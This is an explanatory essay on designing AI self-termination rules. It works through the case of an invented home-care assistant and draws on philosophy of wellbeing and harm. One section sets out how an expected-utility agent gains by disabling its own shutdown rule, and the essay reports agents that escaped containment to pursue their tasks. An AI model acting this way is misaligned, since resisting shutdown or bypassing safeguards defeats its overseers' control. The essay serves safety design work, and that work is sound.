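# Self-termination rules: designing an AI system to shut itself down when it could harm people's wellbeing

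## What a self-termination rule is and where the idea comes from

A self-termination rule makes an AI system shut itself down when a stated condition holds. Engineers can build the rule into the system or attach it from outside. The condition can be almost anything, such as lost contact with the operator, signs that the system is deceiving its overseers, or a certain level of skill at hacking. One version, a natural first thought for anyone who wants a harmless machine, requires the system to shut down when it could interfere with the wellbeing of individuals, or of the families, care circles and other networks they belong to.

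Any such rule has four parts:

- The trip condition is the state of affairs under which the system should stop.
- The detector judges whether the trip condition holds. It may be a few lines of code, a second AI model that reads the first one's output, or the system's own reasoning.
- The shutdown mechanism carries out the stop, for instance by cutting the power, revoking the system's passwords or denying it computing time.
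- The safe state is the condition in which the stopped system does no further harm and leaves no one stranded.

A lift's emergency brake has the same parts as a self-termination rule. The trip condition is excessive speed, a governor detects it, clamps grip the rails, and the safe state is a car held still in the shaft. Both can fail in the same two ways. A false trip is a shutdown when the trip condition does not hold, and a missed trip is a failure to shut down when it does.

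An off switch that people press has no detector, so somebody has to notice the trouble, decide that it is bad enough, and reach the switch in time. Legislation on AI "kill switches" has mostly meant this kind of switch. Congressman Ted Lieu's press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) announced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The US Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown under the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), which reported that the bill was still in committee in late November.

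A chatbot that refuses to write a threatening letter ends one request and stays ready for the next, whereas a system that shuts itself down under a self-termination rule stops taking requests from everyone. There are also options between these two. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes an "Agent Kill Switch", sold by the software firm MuleSoft, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is training its models to stop safely when a task turns out to be broken or impossible, which ends the task but leaves the system running.

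### A home-care assistant and a naive rule

The following example is invented, figures included. A home-care assistant serves 200,000 patients. It reminds them of their medicines, orders refills and writes to relatives and carers, and it has 1,000,000 exchanges a day, or five per patient. Its makers want it to be harmless, so they give it this rule:

> Shut down if you could interfere with anyone's wellbeing.

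Taken literally, this rule would stop the assistant at its first reminder, since any reminder could be wrong or could wake a patient who has just fallen asleep after a bad night. The sentiment is hard to fault, but five of the rule's words need revising.

"Anyone" certainly includes the patient. It may also include the daughter who gets an alarming message at three in the morning, the carer whose evenings fill up with the assistant's requests, and perhaps the family as a whole. Lawmakers' thresholds are far higher. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that a draft bill from the AI company Anthropic would let the US government halt a model only over an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. The home-care assistant could send wrong doses for a long time without coming close to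 that threshold, whereas the naive rule would shut it down over one disturbed night.

A detector cannot measure wellbeing directly, so it needs a measurable proxy, such as a questionnaire score or a hospital admission. These proxies do not always match a person's actual wellbeing. A patient who resents the assistant's nagging may give it terrible scores even though it has kept her healthy.

"Interfere" is an awkward word here because the assistant's job is to interfere. Getting someone to take a pill he would have forgotten is interference in the plain sense of the word. The makers presumably meant interference that leaves the patient worse off, but to judge that they need a baseline to compare his situation with, such as life without the assistant or life with a competent human nurse. Whether he counts as worse off depends on which baseline they choose.

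A rule that tells an AI system to shut itself down when it "could" harm people doesn't specify how likely the harm must be. If the system handles a million exchanges a day, even a mishap with a one-in-a-million chance per exchange happens about once a day on average.

A self-termination rule implicitly forbids the shutdown it requires, because shutting down could also interfere with someone's wellbeing. If the assistant shuts down at eight in the evening, for example, patients who have come to rely on it may miss their doses.

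### From tripwires to self-deleting machines

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general idea its usual name, "tripwires", in *Superintelligence* (2014). Tripwires are mechanisms that check an AI system for signs of danger and shut it down if they find them. As John Danaher explains in a summary for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Bostrom divided ways of controlling an advanced AI into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes the goals it pursues. Tripwires are a form of capability control.

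Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, was lukewarm about capability control methods in general. In *Superintelligence 13 capability control methods*, she wrote that isolating an AI, stunting it or fitting it with tripwires seems only to stall it, and that somebody less careful will eventually build an unconstrained one. She added that this might be too pessimistic. Her objection concerns a race towards superintelligence, so it has little force against a tripwire in a home-care assistant, whose makers would be content with a system that stalls.

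(The word has since acquired a second sense. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) uses "tripwire" for a level of capability that obliges a developer to take agreed precautions. There a company acts on the finding, and nothing shuts down by itself.)

In 2016 Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford presented work on agents that, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's summary, human or automatic overseers can safely and repeatedly interrupt. Press coverage focused on human overseers. TechRadar's *Don't panic* quoted the researchers on the "big red button" that an operator presses to lead the agent into a safer situation. Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence at Sheffield, welcomed the research. In a comment to the BBC, quoted in the blog post *Killing an AI* (2016), he said that an instant off switch was paramount, but that a program that could "detect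 when it is going wrong and stop itself" would be even better. His example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that had begun to post racist and sexist messages. He called the task "a really enormous scientific challenge", and Tay was arguably an easy case, since anyone who read its messages could see the problem. An error such as a refill order for the wrong strength of heart medicine is harder to detect because the order looks normal.

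Amateurs and professionals have repeatedly reinvented the idea on internet forums. LessWrong, a forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, has a *Tripwire* page that defines the term and collects posts about it. GreaterWrong's *Tripwire* listing, a mirror of the same forum, includes two proposals from the second half of May 2023 alone: "Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire", named after a cartoon character who longs to vanish once his task is done, and "Shutdown-Seeking AI". Some proposals make self-deletion the system's first goal and then put obstacles in its way. Others are based on the hope that a decision to harm someone would contradict the system's reason for existing and so halt it. In July 2023 a newcomer to the thread *All AGI Safety questions welcome* (2023) raised a question that underlies all of these proposals, asking why an AI would try to stop a shutdown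 algorithm that is built into it.

### Why an agent might work against its own rule

The standard answer starts from an idealised agent, the expected-utility maximiser. Such an agent has a utility function U, which assigns a number to every outcome according to the agent's goals. For each action a it weights the utility of every possible outcome o by its probability and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

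It then picks the action with the highest total.

Suppose the home-care assistant were an agent of this kind, with utility equal to the number of exchanges it completes over the next 30 days, which is 30,000,000 if it runs throughout. Suppose also that the self-termination rule has a 1% chance of shutting it down tonight, and that it would then stay off for the whole period. Leaving the rule alone has an expected utility of 0.99 × 30,000,000, or 29,700,000. Disabling the rule yields 30,000,000 minus the exchanges lost in doing so. Disabling it therefore has the higher expected utility whenever that loss is under 300,000 exchanges, or roughly seven hours of service. Because only completed exchanges count, the assistant has this incentive without valuing its survival or fearing shutdown, and harm to patients doesn't enter the calculation.

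Steve Omohundro made the general argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Its best-known illustration is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", which Conitzer (2026) quotes in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. A machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so a sufficiently intelligent one has a reason to disable the switch. A machine whose objective is to cure cancer or compute the digits of pi has the same reason. Russell claims this holds for "more or less" any definite objective. Conitzer relies on that qualification, because an agent whose objective is to be shut down is the obvious exception.

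Building a rule into an AI system's program does not make the rule part of the system's goal. A commenter in Grace's reading group proposed a machine that halts and awaits instructions as soon as it is 99.95% sure of having improved some objective X by at least 1%. Another replied that if the system optimises X, the halt is just an obstacle in its source code, and a powerful enough optimiser would find a way round it. The proposer answered that each small step could be the whole goal, with a person approving every step. That removes the conflict with the halt, but a third commenter objected that a harmless strategy might work only up to some point between two checkpoints, and the system could then switch to a harmful one and do damage before anyone looks.

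Another obvious fix is to include the patients' wellbeing in the assistant's utility function. The assistant would then have a reason to shut down whenever it estimated that doing so was better for them. But the utility function would have to specify everything the naive rule left vague, and where it was wrong, the assistant would have a reason to override the rule in exactly the cases where it should shut down. A different fix, called utility indifference, adjusts the agent's goals so that it expects equal value whether or not it is shut down. If the adjustment makes shutdown too valuable, the agent has a reason to provoke it. Researchers use the term "shutdown problem" for the challenge of building a useful agent that shuts down when it should and neither prevents nor provokes its own shutdown.

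It is unclear how far this argument applies to existing systems, because no deployed system is a pure expected-utility maximiser and, as Conitzer points out, a goal in a language model's prompt is only one of the things that shape its output. The argument still has some experimental support. Conitzer cites work on game-playing agents that learned from curiosity and came to avoid dying. Death only sent them back to the start of the game, but the start had become too familiar to be interesting. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that in July 2026, agents stuck on difficult security tasks broke out of their isolated environment and into another company's systems to look for answers. The agents bypassed a containment measure rather than a shutdown rule, but they did treat a safeguard as an obstacle to the task, which is the step in the argument that sceptics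 have most reason to question.

### The trouble with explicit conditions

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) point out that someone has to specify a tripwire's trip condition explicitly, and it "seems doubtful" to them that any such condition could withstand subversion by a sufficiently intelligent agent. A designer must define the danger in words or code, and that definition must hold up against a system that may gain by staying just outside it. Conitzer similarly objects that the people watching may not know what to look for or how to look for it, particularly if the AI is trying to avoid detection.

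This is an unproven judgement from the paper's closing discussion, and it concerns agents far more capable than a medicine reminder. In IBTimes UK's *AI expert Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom raised two separate worries about off switches. One was that a superintelligent machine would anticipate threats and plan around them, as humans do. The other was that people become too dependent on a system to turn it off. The second problem already applies to a home-care assistant with 200,000 patients, even if the assistant isn't very intelligent.

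Martin and colleagues suggested replacing the explicit condition with rewards that make the agent seek its own destruction as soon as it is competent enough to bring that about. Such an agent would stop because it had become too capable, regardless of whether a patient had come to harm. Anyone who wants a rule about wellbeing therefore still needs an explicit condition, and has to make it robust.

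### Automatic shutdown in late 2026

For most of 2026, stopping a misbehaving AI system was a slow job done by people. In September, an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training environment that should have been sealed, and the company took two and a half hours to stop it (Stan, 2026). Under a procedure OpenAI published in August, automated monitors page staff when they detect a problem. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The same document says the company's end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". In early September, OpenAI told two members of Congress that its engineers were building automated shutdown capabilities, according to The Next Web (2026). Axios reported that Anthropic was concentrating more on testing whether its monitors can spot sabotage.

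In November OpenAI announced a system called Control Room. Each research job gets an identity number and attaches it to every request for model output. The software that runs the model checks the number with Control Room before it answers, and refuses if the job has been stopped. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* reports that all output ends within 35 seconds of the instruction to stop. The delay occurs because the software stores permissions briefly to handle the traffic. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) adds that output also stops if Control Room itself goes down, and that either a person or a monitoring system can give the instruction.

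Speed matters a lot at the scale of the hypothetical assistant. If its million daily exchanges were spread evenly, it would handle about 104,000 in two and a half hours, 21,000 in half an hour and 400 in 35 seconds.

When a monitoring system triggers the shutdown, Control Room does what a self-termination rule requires, because a detector finds a problem and a mechanism stops the output without waiting for a person. But the detector looks for misbehaviour by research agents, which can be stopped with almost no harm. A research job that loses its model keeps running without making progress, whereas a patient who loses the assistant at eight in the evening may go without her medicine.

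## Choosing whom the rule protects and what counts as wellbeing

The naive rule protects "anyone", and the home-care assistant affects many more people than its 200,000 patients, so its makers have to limit whom the rule covers. If each patient has one relative and one carer who hear from it regularly, the assistant deals with 600,000 people (another invented figure), not counting the pharmacists who fill its orders or the neighbours who hold spare keys.

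The designers could borrow a boundary from English care law. The *Care Act 2014* requires local authorities to promote the wellbeing of the individuals they deal with, including carers as well as the adults who use services, according to its explanatory notes. Authorities must also try to balance a person's wellbeing with that of the friends and relatives who care for them. A rule with the same scope would protect the patients and the relatives and carers the assistant writes to. It would not cover the pharmacist, although a large number of mistaken orders could make her week miserable.

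Naming the people still leaves open what it means for one of them to be worse off.

### Three theories of wellbeing

Parfit divided theories of what is good for a person into hedonistic, desire and objective list theories in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984). This division has since become standard, according to *Well-Being* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

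For a hedonist, wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain, so a detector built on this theory would track mood, pain and distress. Parfit rejected the simplest version of hedonism because quenching a thirst and solving a problem have no distinctive feeling in common. Their common feature is that people want each experience while having it. Parfit's alternative, preference-hedonism, holds that the better of two experiences is the one the person prefers. He gives the example of Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred thinking clearly in torment to being happy and confused. A detector that used only a pain score would wrongly rate such a patient as better off on painkillers.

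On a desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Parfit rejected the version that counts every desire. A person may badly want a sick stranger to recover, but if the stranger recovers and the person never hears of it, her own life has hardly improved. Parfit found the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life, more plausible. A detector built on this theory would need a record of each patient's wishes and would have to check whether they had been fulfilled, even when the patient doesn't know.

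Objective list theorists hold that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent. His examples of bad things include being deceived, being manipulated and losing liberty or dignity. A detector based on this theory would check a list of conditions that somebody has to write. According to the Stanford entry, only reflective judgement can settle what belongs on the list, but hedonism and desire theories rest on reflective judgement too.

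Recent work on AI uses the same three families of theories. *Positive Alignment* (2026) suggests that the goods they identify can reinforce one another, since good character helps people reach worthwhile goals, and reaching them brings satisfaction and happiness. That seems right for a home-care assistant's routine work. For example, a patient who gets the correct pills on time does well on all three theories. But a shutdown rule matters most when things go wrong, and then the same outcome is more likely to count as good on one theory and bad on another.

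### Three patients

Suppose a patient with advanced heart failure asks an AI assistant whether she is getting better. The assistant has her consultant's letter, which is bleak, but tells her she is getting better. She believes it and spends her last months cheerful.

According to hedonism, the lie was good for her, and a detector that tracked her mood would register an improvement. According to the Success Theory, it was bad for her if she wanted people to be honest with her, even though she never found out. Parfit discusses deception in these terms. If an objective list counts deception as bad, the lie was bad for her regardless of what she wanted. Desire theorists and list theorists therefore agree about most patients, but disagree about one who has told her family that she would prefer a kind lie.

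A hedonist can reply that such lies tend to come out, or that she might have used the time to say goodbye. Those are good reasons against lying in general, but they don't apply when the lie succeeds. Robert Nozick's experience machine, the best-known objection to hedonism, has the same structure as her case. The machine would give users any experiences they liked for the rest of their lives, without their knowing that the experiences were unreal, and Nozick thought it would be a big mistake to plug in. The Stanford entry warns against dismissing hedonism on this basis alone. Hedonists can answer that our attachment to reality is useful, because people who pursue real achievements usually end up with more pleasure than people who pursue pleasure directly.

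The next patient smokes, and the assistant raises the subject in all five of its daily exchanges with him. If he quits, a hedonist's verdict on whether the assistant harmed his wellbeing depends on when they measure it. Two weeks into withdrawal he is miserable, but ten years later he may be in much better shape than if he had kept smoking.

Desire theories can imply either that the assistant's pressure to quit harms the smoker or that it helps him, depending on which desires count. Parfit imagined an addictive drug that is neither pleasant nor painful to take, in unlimited supply. The addict wakes each morning with an intense desire for it and satisfies the desire at once. If wellbeing is the sum of satisfied desires, then getting someone addicted benefits her. Parfit found that implausible and preferred to count only "global" desires, which concern a whole life or a large part of it. Most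 people would globally prefer not to be addicted. Cigarettes differ from the drug because they are both enjoyable and harmful, but the choice of desires matters here too. The pressure harms the smoker if his daily cravings are added up, but it may help him if only his wish to be a non-smoker counts, if he has one. If he is 84 and has decided that he would rather keep smoking, the pressure goes against his desires on either version.

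An objective list can include both health and autonomy, which conflict in the smoker's case, and the list gives no way to weigh one against the other. Knowing what is good for him also doesn't settle what anyone may do about it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone can believe that quitting would be best for him and still oppose all paternalistic interference. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want AI companies to offer an opt-in mode optimised for long-term wellbeing, and they try to keep it from becoming paternalistic by having the system explain its pushback and letting the user overrule it. A self-termination rule that covers only wellbeing has no such protection, so if its makers want the smoker to have the final say, they must write control over his own life into the rule.

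The third patient has been housebound for six years and rates her life at 8 out of 10. A volunteer driver could take her to a lunch club every week. She has never asked about services like these, so the assistant has never mentioned them.

The housebound patient is content and has what she wants, so a rule based on hedonism or a simple desire theory would not trip. The Stanford entry describes a similar case, an orphan raised from early childhood to be a monk, who turns down work as a cook or a gardener because he cannot picture life outside. Cases like his lead some desire theorists to ask what a person would want if fully informed. But the entry adds that the person must actually have the desire. If the patient would want the lunch club once she understood it, but does not want it now, then sending the driver today does not yet benefit her. Parfit also counted the preferences a person would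 have had in the lives open to them. On his version, a different life could have been better for the patient even though she is glad of the one she has.

On an objective list her isolation is simply bad for her. The usual complaint is that this is elitist, since it credits people with goods that they neither want nor enjoy. Parfit ended his appendix with a possible compromise, on which such things as knowledge and love are good for a person only in combination with her wanting them. On that view nobody can tell from her file whether the lunch club would do her good. Someone has to offer it and see whether she takes to it. (Whether the assistant's failure to mention it counts as interference is a separate matter, which depends on the baseline.)

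### What a detector could measure

A rating after each exchange would be the quickest proxy for wellbeing, but probably the worst. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 US adults. Some discussed personal problems with a sycophantic AI, meaning one set up to agree with them. Others had a neutral AI, a challenging one or none. People with the sycophantic AI found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than people with the neutral one, but they ended up less satisfied with their real social lives. It is also not enough to measure whether patients follow the assistant's suggestions. Anderson and colleagues cite work by Luettgau and others in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice but their wellbeing did not improve.

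Governments often use life satisfaction instead. People rate their lives from 0 to 10, and changes are measured in WELLBYs. The OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom* defines one WELLBY as a change of one point for one person for one year. *Life satisfaction theories*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, argues that the view of wellbeing behind this measure is really a global desire theory, because a person who rates her whole life is comparing it with what she wants from it overall. So the measure has that theory's weaknesses, and it also misses anything she doesn't know about. The woman with heart failure would give a high score because she believes the lie, and the housebound patient's 8 reflects how little she expects. If the makers asked the question every three months, a harm could also go unrecorded for that long.

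The WHO-5 questionnaire (WHO, 2024) is more sensitive to recent events. Respondents say how often in the last two weeks they have felt cheerful, calm and vigorous, woken up rested, and had days full of things that interest them. Each answer earns 0 to 5 points, and the total is multiplied by four to give a score out of 100. A score below 50 suggests poor mental wellbeing and a need for further assessment. *A New Mental Health Mobile App for Well-Being and Stress Reduction* gives 10 points as the threshold for a clinically meaningful change. One step on one answer is worth 4 points, so a patient's answers have to drop by a total of three steps to cross that threshold.

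None of the five statements is about pain, honesty, family or control over one's life. A man with failing lungs will rarely feel vigorous, however well the assistant treats him. The questions also cover a whole fortnight, during which the assistant has 14,000,000 exchanges, so a disaster yesterday accounts for only one day in fourteen.

Clinical events, such as falls, hospital admissions and deaths, are useful measures because they do not depend on a patient's mood or expectations. But they would miss the lie and the isolation altogether, and they reveal almost nothing about a carer who is wearing herself out. News of an admission may arrive within hours, but the mistake that led to it can have happened much earlier, because a patient on too low a dose of blood-pressure medicine may feel fine for years.

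*IEEE 7010* (Schiff and Ayesh, 2020) introduces an engineering standard for assessing how AI systems affect human wellbeing, written for the people who design, deploy and buy them. Such an assessment can use quarterly survey results, but a shutdown rule that relied on them would usually stop the assistant only after the damage was done. The makers will therefore need some shutdown conditions based on the assistant's own conduct, such as a wrong dose on an order or a false statement about a diagnosis, which a detector could in principle catch the same day.

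### Two kinds of network

The word "network" in the rule could mean people tied to one another, such as a family, a care circle or a village. It could also mean equipment people depend on, such as a pharmacy's ordering system or the telephone network.

A rule should treat a technical network as a route by which harm reaches people, since equipment has no wellbeing of its own. If the assistant sends every refill order twice and the pharmacy's system stalls, this harms people waiting for medicine, many of whom have never heard of the assistant. Monitoring the network also allows earlier detection, because an engineer can spot a stalled queue of orders within minutes, long before anyone fills in a questionnaire. But a network failure may harm people other than patients, relatives and carers, so the makers have to cover networks separately.

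Families are a harder case. For example, a daughter might have rung her father every evening for years, mainly to check that he has taken his pills. An AI assistant then starts reminding him and sending her a summary, and her calls gradually drop to one a fortnight. He enjoys chatting to the assistant, she is glad to have her evenings back, and neither one's life-satisfaction score falls.

A hedonist would see no harm here unless loneliness sets in later, but on the Success Theory there could already be harm. Parfit describes an exile who tried hard to bring up his children well and will never learn that their lives have gone wrong, partly because of his mistakes. On this theory, his life has gone worse because he wanted to be a successful parent and was not. The father with the assistant might be in a similar position if he most wants his daughter to know him well and she has stopped reading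 the summaries. On an objective list that includes close relationships, both of them have lost something. The Care Act's definition of wellbeing includes "domestic, family and personal relationships".

In all of these accounts, a person suffers a loss that their score does not reflect. A more radical claim would be that the family itself has a level of wellbeing, which can fall while every member's stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions group wellbeing only as a question that some philosophers discuss. It also resists a related idea, which some readers find in Aristotle, that a friend's wellbeing is literally part of one's own. One person's wellbeing can depend on another's without including it. The makers can probably ignore group wellbeing, because the losses to father and daughter are reason enough to care about the calls. The calls were also a safeguard, since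 without them nobody will ring to ask about the pills if the assistant stops working one evening.

Ibrahim and colleagues' trial offers some evidence that social life can suffer while other measures hold steady. People with the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those with the neutral AI. The groups did not differ detectably in mood or time spent with others, so a detector that tracked only those measures would have missed the change. The effect was small, though, and the participants were not patients. Satisfaction with one's social life is also a personal measure, so the change still appeared in individuals' scores.

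Another of their experiments is closer to the case of the father and daughter. After one conversation with the sycophantic AI, people felt more strongly that they had already talked their problem through, and expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand it. This might lead to fewer phone calls, but the experiment measured only expectations.

Counting calls would be quick and easy, but fewer calls can be an improvement, for instance if the earlier ones usually ended in a quarrel about pills. A drop in contact is a reason to ask both people about it, but it is only weak evidence of harm until they answer.

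### Combining 200,000 people

Suppose that the makers have settled on a measure. Let w be a person's wellbeing with the assistant and b the same person's wellbeing on the chosen baseline. They could then combine people in at least three ways:

- Sum rule: shut down if the total of (w − b) over all patients is below zero.
- Worst-off rule: shut down if the lowest w among the patients is below the lowest b.
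- Veto rule: shut down if w − b is below −m for any one patient, where m is a margin for small losses.

Suppose the assistant raises the life satisfaction of 199,999 patients by 0.01 points each and lowers that of one patient by 5 points, perhaps through a wrong dose that leaves him disabled. Total life satisfaction rises by 199,999 × 0.01 − 5, or about 1,995 points, so the sum rule does not shut the assistant down.

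What Works Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* (2020) describes the sum rule as the classical utilitarian approach, which gives equal weight to every individual and every point on the scale. The UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* recommends a central value of £13,000 for each point per year. If the changes last a year, the disabled patient's loss is valued at £65,000 and the others' gains at about £26 million. The rule would not shut the system down even if 399 patients each lost 5 points while the rest gained 0.01.

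Many people will find that monstrous, but they may be reacting partly to the size of the gains, which are too small for any patient to notice. If the other 199,999 each gained a full point, shutting down to spare one man would deprive all of them of a real improvement, and the sum rule would seem much more reasonable.

The worst-off rule protects the disabled patient only if he ends up below everyone else. If he falls from 8 to 3, someone among the 200,000 frail and ill people was almost certainly below 3 already. That person gains 0.01, so the lowest score rises and the rule does not trip. If anyone's baseline score is 0, the rule can never trip, because the scale goes no lower. A softer version would keep the sum but give extra weight to people who are badly off. For that version to trip here, the disabled patient's points would have to count about 400 times as much as everyone else's,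 which seems hard to defend.

With a margin of 2 points, the veto rule triggers immediately. Under this rule, small gains to others cannot make up for a grave loss to one person, which is probably what the makers had in mind when they wrote "anyone". But every week, bereavements and infections will lower some patients' scores by more than 2 points, so the rule is useless unless the makers can separate the assistant's effects from everything else. It also ignores losses within the margin. If all 200,000 patients lost 1 point each, the total would fall by 200,000 points without triggering the veto. The sum rule would trigger in that case, which is a reason to use both.

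### A specification

The makers could write down something like this:

> The rule protects every patient, and every relative or carer whom the assistant contacts. The assistant makes a protected person worse off if it damages their health, deceives them about their condition or care, overrides their decisions about daily life, or weakens their ties to family and friends. Protected people may waive any of these protections for themselves, except the one against deception, after hearing what the alternatives are. A patient may decline to hear a prognosis. The assistant must shut down if it causes any one protected person an unplanned hospital admission, a false belief about a diagnosis or treatment, or a fall of 2 points in life satisfaction or 12 points on the WHO-5. It must also shut down if it lowers the patients' total life satisfaction or the number of patients in regular contact with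 family or friends, or if it disrupts a pharmacy, telephone or other service that people depend on.

The second line shortens the Care Act's list, which has nine items and also covers housing, work and a person's contribution to society. The waiver follows the Act's starting assumption that individuals are the best judges of their own wellbeing. Under the waiver, the smoker can tell the assistant to drop the subject, and the assistant must describe the lunch club before treating the housebound patient's silence as a refusal.

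This specification rejects the hedonist view of wellbeing. The system will not tell the woman with heart failure a comforting lie, even if she would have been happier with it. The smoker may decline the advice and die early without triggering the rule. The housebound patient may hear about the lunch club, fail to imagine what it would be like, and stay at home. One father's lost calls will not trigger the rule either, because the fifth line counts contact only across all patients. The makers could move contact into the fourth line, but then a single family drifting apart would shut the system down, and all the other patients would lose their reminders.

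The fourth line already sacrifices a lot to protect one person, since in the worked example 199,999 patients lose their small gains. Even so, the veto and the sum can both miss some harms. Suppose 1,000 patients each lose 1.5 points of life satisfaction while the other 199,000 each gain 0.01. Nobody has lost 2 points and the total has risen by 490, so the assistant keeps running unless one of the other conditions applies.

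## Defining interference

The specification requires the assistant to shut down if it causes a protected person an unplanned hospital admission. But frail people often have unplanned admissions that the assistant did not cause. If each of the 200,000 patients has one every four years on average (an invented figure), about 137 go into hospital every day, or one every ten or eleven minutes, even when the assistant makes no mistakes. A rule triggered by any unplanned admission, whatever its cause, would therefore shut the assistant down on its first morning.

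A patient's decline counts as interference only if the assistant caused it. To judge that, the makers have to choose a baseline and test whether something the assistant did or failed to do caused any shortfall from it.

### Four baselines

The easiest baseline to measure is the person's own earlier state. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* lists "worse off than before" as one of the ways philosophers have understood the bad state that harm puts someone in. The woman with advanced heart failure will be worse off next month whatever the assistant does, so a rule with this baseline would count her decline as harm by the assistant. It would also miss harm to people who are recovering. Suppose a patient who comes home after pneumonia should be on her feet in two weeks, but needs six because the assistant ordered the wrong antibiotic. She still feels a little better every week, so the rule never shuts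 the assistant down.

Another possible baseline is the world without the system. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) uses a version of this for software that helps human experts make predictions, where the software can cause harm only in cases the expert would have got right alone. In home care this baseline is too lenient. A man who forgets most of his blood-pressure tablets when nobody reminds him is probably better off with an assistant that reminds him daily but orders tablets of half the right strength, so the rule would let it keep ordering the wrong strength indefinitely. The baseline is also ambiguous, because the world without the assistant could be one where it was never installed or one where it vanished tonight. The daughter from the previous section would still be ringing her father every evening in the first case, but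 not in the second.

If the makers instead compared what the assistant did with the best thing it could have done, they would count nearly all of a million daily exchanges as harmful, because hardly any is the best possible one. A reminder at eight o'clock does its job, but one at ten past would have let the patient finish his breakfast. Immerman describes a case that shows the problem in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*. Someone cheers up a sad friend with a few kind words, but would otherwise have taken her out for a meal, which would have cheered her up more. It is absurd to call the kind words harmful.

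The last baseline is what the person has a right to expect. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) illustrates it with a diner who leaves no tip. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, he arguably harms the waiter, but in a European country where nobody expects a tip he doesn't. This baseline misses harm caused by correct service. Suppose the assistant reminds a patient to take a newly prescribed antibiotic, and she has a severe reaction because of an allergy nobody knew about. She received the service she had a right to expect, so by this baseline she wasn't harmed, even though the reminder led to the reaction. That may be the right result for a shutdown rule, since stopping the assistant would protect no one else. A more awkward problem is that the company that makes the assistant sets these expectations through its promises, so if it promises very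 little, the assistant will rarely count as harmful.

### The counterfactual account and its critics

Most philosophers who write about harm start from what would have happened otherwise. On the counterfactual comparative account, as Hanna formulates it in *Harm* (2015), an event is overall harmful for a person if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur, meaning the world most like ours apart from the missing event. This account handles the 137 admissions well. Nearly all of those patients would have gone into hospital without the assistant's messages, so the assistant did not harm them.

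The philosopher Ben Bradley rejected this account and its rivals in *Doing Away with Harm* (2012). He called the notion of harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and recommended that moral theorists stop using it. His objections from preemption and omission matter a great deal for a shutdown rule.

Preemption occurs when one cause produces an effect that another cause would otherwise have produced. In Bradley's example, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so on the counterfactual account the heart attack did him no harm. In the home-care case, the assistant orders the wrong dose of a heart medicine, but the pharmacy's software, using the same outdated record, would have sent the same wrong dose an hour later. The patient is no worse off than he would have been, so a purely counterfactual rule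 doesn't trigger a shutdown, and it never will if the two systems always share their records.

Immerman's solution is to compare what an agent did with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at all. He applies it to a man who chokes a philosopher and who, without his anger-management training, would have torn the philosopher's arms off. Choking is worse than being left in peace, so the man harmed his victim. This works because both attacks are the same man's. It doesn't help with the pharmacy, because if the assistant does nothing, the pharmacy's software still sends the tablets. (Immerman considers harms that involve several agents separately.)

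Hanna instead makes the comparison with a world in which the agent does not freely perform an act of the same type, and sorts acts into types by the agent's fundamental intentions. Immerman finds the notion of fundamental intentions obscure, and it is even harder to apply to an order that went wrong because of an outdated record. Hanna's distinction between overall harm and *pro tanto* harm, or harm in some respect, is more useful here. A designer could make the rule respond to a wrong dose that is harmful in itself, even when the patient would have ended up in the same condition without it.

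The omission objection is that the counterfactual account counts some failures to benefit people as harms. In one example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so on the counterfactual account Batman harmed him. Bradley thinks this is implausible, because merely failing to benefit people isn't harming them.

Hanna accepts the conclusion that Bradley finds implausible. He argues that the Joker harmed Robin by changing Batman's mind and so preventing Robin from getting a benefit. If that interference was harmful because of its effect on Robin, then so was Batman's change of mind, which had the same effect. Hanna gives a stronger example in a footnote, where someone who steals medicine on its way to a dying woman harms her, although the theft only stops a benefit from reaching her. He also denies that every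 failure to help counts as harm. If Batman wonders whether to give Robin the Batmobile and decides against it, the closest world without that decision may be one in which he never had the thought. Robin has no Batmobile in that world either, so the decision would not have harmed him.

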